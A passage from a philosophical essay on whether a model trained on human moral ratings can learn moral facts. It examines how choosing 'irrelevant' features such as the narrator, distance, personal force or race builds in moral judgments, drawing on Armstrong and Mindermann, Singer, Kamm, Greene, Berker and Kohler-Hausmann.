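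A weaker assumption is that people are close to noisily rational but may have some systematic biases. This still doesn't identify the sound standard, because if we prefer the explanation with the smallest bias, we will choose the different standard, which fits the ratings with no bias at all. Assuming a small bias rules out absurd explanations, but a plausible mistake that everyone makes can still be taken for part of their standard.

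Researchers can also list biases and estimate them together with people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that does this for people who plan only a short way ahead or value the near future too highly. A developer could add a term for the narrator to a model of moral ratings, then leave it out when predicting the right verdict. This gives the sound standard, but only because the developer has listed the narrator as a source of bias. The model would still treat any unlisted bias as part of morality.

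The developer can also learn the bias from tasks where the right answer is known. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain act deserves a 4 whoever describes it, but annotators give it a 6 when the injured party describes it. The developer can then subtract 2 points from every story that an injured party tells. This too recovers the sound standard if the agreed answers are right and the bias is the same size elsewhere. But sympathy for the injured party might add 2 points in stories about promises and none in stories about money. To agree on the 4, everyone must also have already judged the narrator irrelevant, at least in the known cases.

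Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how someone makes a decision as well as what they decide. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have concluded from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident behaviour that he has the better hand. Both calculations lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could look for the part that estimates the strength of the cards. This works only if the names in the program mean what they seem to mean, and nobody has a comparable program for a human annotator.

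Some researchers explain apparent biases as a sensible use of limited time and attention, or as behaviour that would have served people well in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach could in theory provide useful assumptions about how people plan, but they consider it extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

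People constantly judge what others want and where others have made a mistake, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

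## Whether choosing the irrelevant features takes moral knowledge

A list of nuisance variables is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann think nobody can do without. If a developer lists the narrator, the model has to stop rating Tom 2 points more harshly when Kevin tells the story, although the labels fit either standard equally well. If this is a moral decision, the developer has already answered part of the question that the model was meant to answer. The argument has four steps:

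1. To call a feature a nuisance is to claim that the right verdict stays the same when that feature changes.
2. Whether the right verdict depends on a feature is a question about what matters morally.
3. A developer who trains a model to be invariant imposes an answer to that question, whatever the labels are.
4. The model therefore gets this answer from the developer and does not learn it from the labels.

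One possible objection to step 2 is that every measurement involves ignoring things. A chemist knows that the colour of a weighing scale should not affect the reading, and knowing this reveals nothing about the substance being weighed. But a chemist who has doubts can test the scale with an object of known weight, whereas testing annotators on an act of known wrongness requires someone's moral judgment. Shaw and colleagues relied on their own moral judgment when they decided which distractors to leave out.

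Wang and colleagues make the same concession for reward models in a footnote, where they define "true" causality as whatever the user believes to be true. Suppose one company considers compliments padding, while another serves lonely people and considers warmth part of a good answer. From the same labels, the first would train a model that ignores compliments and the second a model that rewards them, and by the footnote's definition both models would have learned the true relationship. This is reasonable for a product, since a company may decide what its product should do, but less reasonable for moral verdicts, because believing that a brother has no special claim to Tom's Saturday does not make it true.

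### How much a list supplies

Suppose Tom has promised to help Kevin. He works overtime instead, takes an injured neighbour to hospital instead, keeps his promise, or stays at home because Kevin has called to say he no longer needs help. Tom, Kevin or an outsider tells each story, which makes twelve cases. If every verdict is either "wrong" or "not wrong", there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of verdicts, and picking one takes twelve yes-or-no answers, or 12 bits.

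A developer who declares the narrator irrelevant sorts the cases into four groups of three. All the cases in a group must get the same verdict, so only 2⁴ = 16 sets of verdicts remain. The developer has supplied 8 of the 12 bits, and the labels must supply the other 4.

Those 4 bits are important because in one of the 16 remaining sets, Tom is blamed for keeping his promise and excused for leaving Kevin to earn more money. The list does not exclude that set, so the model still has to learn from the labels that breaking a promise for money is wrong.

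The figure of two thirds measures what share of the verdicts follows from the list, not how difficult or important those verdicts are, so it shouldn't be read as the developer's share of the moral knowledge. With twelve narrators instead of three, there would be 48 cases, and the same decision would supply 44 of the 48 bits, or 92%, even though the developer would have made hardly any further moral claim.

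Still, sorting the cases correctly takes knowledge. There are 15,400 ways to divide twelve cases into four groups of three. If Tom acts wrongly only when he leaves for the overtime, no matter who tells the story, 280 of these divisions avoid grouping cases that have different right verdicts, so a random division has less than a 2% chance of avoiding that mistake.

A correct grouping also helps a model make better use of imperfect labels. Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the majority of three labels is wrong with probability

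3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about half as often as a single label. The table shows what happens under other conditions.

| How the three labels are used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Each label separately | 20.0% |
| Majority, independent mistakes | 10.4% |
| Majority, half of each label's mistakes shared by all three | 13.1% |
| Majority, all mistakes shared | 20.0% |
| Majority, independent mistakes, but one case deserves a different verdict | 43.2% |

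Taking the majority label across the three versions corrects a mistake that annotators make only when Kevin tells the story. It doesn't help if they all think that double pay excuses anything, because then they make the same mistake in all three versions.

The last row shows the effect of a list that wrongly includes a morally relevant feature. Suppose the three versions describe Kevin as a friend, a colleague and a brother, and only the brother deserves a different verdict. The majority is then wrong about the brother 70.4% of the time and about each of the others 29.6% of the time. The developer's moral mistake more than doubles the average error of the labels. Asymmetric counterfactuals, such as the insult "That's so gay" and its counterpart with "straight", can do similar damage to a toxicity classifier.

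### Distance

Philosophers argued about which features are irrelevant long before anyone trained models to ignore them. For example, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in to save the child, even if it ruins their clothes. He adds that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, and that people in rich countries should therefore give far more to famine relief than they do.

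Singer writes that the irrelevance of distance needs little defence. He thinks impartiality forbids treating people differently merely because they are far away. He grants that distance can affect how well someone can understand a problem and help with it, but argues that fast communication and expert relief workers have largely removed these effects.

That qualification matters for counterfactual invariance because changing the nuisance variable in a counterfactual pair also changes whatever that variable causes. If greater distance makes help less likely to arrive, a model that is fully invariant to distance must also ignore the lower chance of success. Singer claims only that distance doesn't matter in itself, while a developer who lists distance as irrelevant also claims that none of its effects matter. Similarly, someone can think that the narrator is irrelevant in itself and still want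 a model to consider the unpaid rent that only Tom would mention.

More than thirty years later, Singer (2004) wrote in *Outsiders* that he knew of nobody who had disputed the claim about distance itself. In another chapter of the same book, *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2004) challenges the question philosophers usually ask, which is whether people have a stronger duty to help strangers who are near than strangers who are far away. Kamm objects that a person who can help may also be near to or far from things other than the stranger. For example, someone might be far from a drowning child but own a boat moored beside the pond. A developer who wanted a model to ignore distance would therefore have to specify which distances it should ignore.

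Kamm has also argued that distance can matter morally. According to a University of Southampton summary of the debate, she thinks morality allows people to act from their own point of view, from which what is close seems more important. Singer thinks morality requires an impartial point of view. Data on how much people give to near and distant strangers could not settle the disagreement, since both philosophers can accept that people favour those who are near.

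### Pushing someone or using a switch

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has tried to use experiments to show that some moral intuitions are unreliable. He criticizes deontological judgments, which treat certain acts as violations of rights or duties even when those acts would produce the best outcome. He thinks consequentialist judgments, which depend only on outcomes, do not have this problem.

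*Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010, work in progress) describes an experiment with four versions of a story in which someone stops a runaway trolley from killing five people by making a man fall from a footbridge onto the track. Separate groups of people said whether this was morally acceptable.

| How the man falls | Share who found it acceptable |
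|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Someone opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
| Someone opens a trapdoor with a switch elsewhere | 63% |

Touch and distance made little difference, but people approved about twice as often when the act didn't involve pushing. Greene calls the pushing "personal force" and argues that it is morally irrelevant, so judgments that respond to it are at least somewhat unreliable.

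The philosopher Selim Berker had objected in 2009 that the scientific findings contribute nothing to such an argument. He argued that the conclusion depends on an intuition about which features are morally relevant, and that this intuition does not come from any experiment. Greene agrees that his premise about personal force is not scientific, but denies that this makes the science useless. Research shows that race affects the decisions of juries in death-penalty cases. Together with the premise that juries ought to ignore race, this finding implies that some of their decisions are unfair. The argument needs both premises, and only research could have established the first.

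Greene is right that the experiments contribute something, but he and Berker agree about where judgments of irrelevance come from. Data can show that an influence exists and how large it is, but someone still has to judge that it should not exist. Kern and colleagues could likewise measure the effect of an annotation form, and it takes a further judgment, though an easy one, to conclude that the form has nothing to do with whether a tweet is hateful.

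A model trained on equal numbers of answers to each of Greene's four stories, and trained to ignore personal force, would predict 46.5% approval for every story, the average of the four figures. That average doesn't show whether killing the man is right.

Adding features to the list of irrelevant ones can amount to choosing between moral theories. Greene reports that people also respond to whether someone's death is a means of saving the others or a side effect, a distinction that many philosophers consider highly relevant. He suspects that this response is a by-product of how the brain represents actions. If a developer follows him and lists this distinction, along with every other feature except the number of deaths, the model can learn either to approve or to disapprove of killing one person to save five. It can't learn to approve when the killing is done with a switch and disapprove when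 it is done with a push, as the majorities in the experiment did. Another developer could use the same labels, leave the distinction off the list, and train a model that draws it.

Greene later tried to identify untrustworthy judgments by how people reach them. In *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, Lott (2016) describes Greene's 2014 argument that people's automatic reactions are reliable only where they have had enough evolutionary, cultural or personal experience to learn from trial and error. Greene concluded that people should rely more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar.

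A developer following this approach would give less weight to quick labels on unfamiliar cases, without listing any features. This wouldn't help much with Tom, because people have plenty of experience with broken promises. The approach also requires a standard for what counts as an error. A cook learns by trial and error which dishes taste good because diners complain about bad ones. If everyone in a society approves of a cruel custom, its members may only learn from experience to approve more quickly.

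Lott criticises another of Greene's examples, the condemnation of sex between adult siblings who take precautions against having children. Greene argues that people's revulsion evolved to prevent genetic disease, which is not a concern here, so they should not condemn the couple unless they have another reason to. Lott replies that whether they should condemn the couple depends entirely on whether there is another reason. If there is, the origin of the revulsion doesn't refute it, and if there isn't, people should stop condemning the couple wherever the revulsion came from. Lott accepts that learning the origin of the revulsion may prompt people to look for reasons. Similarly, finding that disgust affects a set of labels gives a developer grounds to examine them, but not yet to change them.

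### Changing race and nothing else

Apart from the question of whether a feature matters, some scholars doubt that anyone can change race or sex while everything else stays the same. Judea Pearl, whose work popularised causal graphs, wrote that discrimination cases depend on whether an employer would have treated someone of another race in the same way, with everything else equal. The 2023 blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* quotes this test and the objection that it reduces race to something like skin type.

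The objection comes from Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Researchers sometimes test for discrimination by showing employers or officials two matched files that differ only in a sign of race. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that they can make such a change in practice, but argues that it doesn't isolate race. She holds that racial categories are the product of slavery, colonisation, segregation and other social practices, and that they affect how people interpret a person's other characteristics. Two otherwise identical files may therefore describe people who differ in more than race.

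Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply a similar argument to causal graphs. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male graduate applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to the competitive ones. A standard graph has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. To measure the direct effect of sex on admission, an analyst imagines everyone applying to the same department and then changes only the sex on the application form.

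This calculation assumes modularity, the assumption that an analyst could change one causal link without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If the fields that women enter are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, an analyst can't hold those fields fixed and still be studying the same status. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that social categories usually do not allow the intervention that counterfactual tests require.

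*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) responds by dropping the assumption of modularity and using backtracking counterfactuals, which describe what else would have had to be different for a person to belong to another group. A more common response is to study perceived race instead of race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among causal inference researchers. They question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination, as these researchers commonly assume.

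Perceived race is a natural choice for models that read text, since a classifier has only the words to go on. A program can change the names Tom and Kevin to Emeka and Darius, and anyone can check whether the verdict changes. Kohler-Hausmann's argument raises doubts about what a pass or a failure means, though it doesn't make the test meaningless. Readers may see double pay as greed or as need, depending on the group a man's name suggests. Someone then has to decide whether the difference is prejudice or a reasonable inference about the man's circumstances.

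Kohler-Hausmann thinks that this decision always requires a moral theory, because discrimination, like cruelty, is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes an act and evaluates it. She argues that to call an act discriminatory, we need an account of what the social categories mean and a theory of what is fair given that meaning. On this view, a developer who adds race to the list of nuisance variables has to make moral judgments even to say what a change of race is.

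### Irrelevance that follows from consistency

Some features can be judged irrelevant with very little moral knowledge. If two texts describe the same act in the same circumstances, the act can't be wrong in one and permissible in the other, because moral verdicts are about acts and not about descriptions of acts. A developer needs only this principle to require the same verdict on both texts, and doesn't have to know whether the act is wrong or have any view about promises, money or friendship.

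The five changes to Tom's story show how far the principle reaches.

| Change | Does consistency alone require the same verdict? |
|---|---|
| The sentences change places | Yes, if both versions imply the same facts |
| Tom or Kevin tells the story | Yes, if the facts are certain; no, if readers must decide whom to believe |
| The characters have other names | Yes, for the names alone; no, if they suggest another religion or generation |
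| The bins smell | No |
| Kevin is Tom's brother | No |

One version adds the fact that the bins smell, so the two versions describe slightly different situations. Someone who thought promises lapse when the bins smell would be absurd but not inconsistent.

Singer's appeal to principles such as universalizability, which requires the same judgment in all relevantly similar cases, has the same limit. Someone who thinks everyone should first help the people nearest to them applies one rule to everybody. To reject this rule, Singer has to say that near and distant strangers are relevantly similar, which is the point in dispute.

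Even in the easiest cases, someone must judge that two texts imply the same facts. The wordings of the disease problem are equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200, and Mandel doubted that it does. But this is a question about language, which a developer can investigate by asking readers what they understood. So for sentence order and similar changes, choosing a nuisance takes moral knowledge only in a very weak sense.

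### Irrelevance that nearly everyone accepts

Where consistency isn't enough, people may still agree on what is irrelevant more easily than on verdicts. Two people who argue about whether Tom was wrong to take the overtime will probably agree that the bins have nothing to do with it. Greene relies on this kind of agreement to defend his premise about personal force. He thinks nearly everyone accepts the premise, whether they lean towards deontology or consequentialism, so he isn't assuming what he wants to prove.

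Kilov and colleagues similarly suggest that invariance tests can work where the right answer is hard to specify, as long as researchers can separate relevant from irrelevant features when they design the cases. They avoid using a language model to grade answers because the grader would need the moral sensitivity being tested. But a language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the supposedly irrelevant details, so part of the moral judgment has moved from grading the answers to writing the cases.

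Whether people agree that a feature is irrelevant can also depend on how vaguely it is described. Berker doubts that the features behind deontological judgments would still seem irrelevant if they were described exactly. Most people would accept that "who Kevin is" shouldn't affect the verdict if they take it to mean his name or looks, but they may change their minds when they learn that it includes his being Tom's brother. The people Sauter and Schirmer surveyed responded to such relationships, so a developer who lists them as irrelevant can't expect general agreement.

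This makes agreement most useful where the moral stakes are low. Smells, weather and typefaces can cause real errors in a model, and agreement would let a developer list them as irrelevant with confidence, but it wouldn't justify listing the relationship between Tom and Kevin.

### Influences that annotators disown

A developer could also let the annotators decide which features are irrelevant. Suppose an annotator rates Tom's behaviour 7 when Kevin tells the story and 5 when Tom does. The developer shows the annotator both ratings and asks whether the difference should stand. If the annotator says no and settles on 5, the narrator's influence is an error by the annotator's own standard. The answer also shows which rating to keep, which invariance alone can't determine.

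With five candidate features there are 32 possible lists of irrelevant features, and the annotators' answers would determine which one to use. The developer would no longer need an opinion about each feature, only the general principle that an influence people reject on reflection shouldn't count. This seems to me the best reply to the argument, because it turns judgments of irrelevance into data a model can learn from.

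The principle works even when people can't avoid the influence themselves. Philosophers who called themselves experts on the effect of wording were as prone to it as others, but they could presumably still say that the wording of the disease problem should not matter. A model trained on their considered answers could then be less affected by wording than they are.

The annotators' answers also have weaknesses. An annotator who sees both ratings side by side may make them equal to look consistent, or may disown a reaction to dialect to avoid seeming prejudiced. Annotators can also still disagree after reflection. If 97 of 100 disown the effect of sentence order, the developer can safely list it as irrelevant. But if 40 disown the difference between a friend and a brother and 60 stand by it, the developer has to choose whether to follow the majority, train separate models or judge the matter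 independently. Annotators also won't disown an irrelevant influence if they all consider it legitimate.

### Revising the list

Developers don't have to get the list right at the first attempt. The philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise either until the two fit together. In the wider form of this method, they also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

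A developer could treat the list of nuisance variables as a set of provisional principles. Suppose the first list includes relationships. The resulting model assigns a father who misses his daughter's birthday no more blame than a neighbour who misses it. If the developer finds this verdict unacceptable, they remove relationships from the list, unless a good argument for impartiality persuades them that the verdict is right.

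Singer's discussion of special duties shows how such a revision might go. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that people owe more kindness to their family, friends, neighbours and compatriots than to others, and perhaps more to members of their own race. Singer points out that a duty to favour one's own race once seemed as obvious as a duty to favour one's friends. An intuition's strength is therefore not enough to justify it, so he proposes asking whether a special duty has an impartial justification.

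He thinks that duties to family and friends pass this test. Few people can live well without close relationships, and trying to suppress parents' love for their children does great harm. Some early kibbutzim, the collective settlements in Israel, raised children communally and frowned on parents' special affection for their own, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to kiss their children. Favouring one's own race fails the test, because it has led to terrible crimes and done little good.

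In Tom's case, the test supports treating a friend or a brother differently from a stranger. It doesn't clearly settle whether a brother has a stronger claim than a friend, since both relationships contribute to a good life. A developer might reasonably give the friend and brother versions the same verdict, or might give them different verdicts in the belief that families depend more on mutual help.

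Revising the list of irrelevant features makes a bad list less dangerous, but it takes more moral judgment, because someone has to decide which to give up whenever the list conflicts with a verdict. Two careful developers who start from different convictions may also end up with different lists.

### Learning moral facts from data

The argument shows that a system without any moral assumptions could not work out which acts are really wrong, no matter how many human verdicts it collected. Before it can treat verdicts as evidence, it needs some view about which influences on them are mistakes.

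Given a few assumptions that almost nobody disputes, such as that the order of sentences doesn't matter, a system can still learn a great deal from labels. It can learn how people weigh a promise against a day's pay, find verdicts that conflict with one another, and apply what it has learned to new cases. It may even predict what people would say after reflection better than they can themselves. This amounts to learning moral facts only if people's considered judgments are a good guide to those facts, which more labels can't establish.

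A language model could supply the assumptions instead of a developer, because its training texts include many discussions of what matters morally. Methods such as Crome already use a language model to name the relevant features. But the model then relies on the judgments of the people who wrote those texts.

Suppose a system had learned from Victorians who shared the outlook Sidgwick described, and had asked them which influences on their verdicts they rejected. It might have learned to ignore sentence order and nearby smells, but to give more weight to the interests of white people. It would have passed every invariance test those Victorians thought fair. If it had also read the arguments against racial partiality, it could have added race to its list of irrelevant influences, as many people later did. But it would have had to recognise that those arguments were good, even though its annotators'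 labels counted against them.
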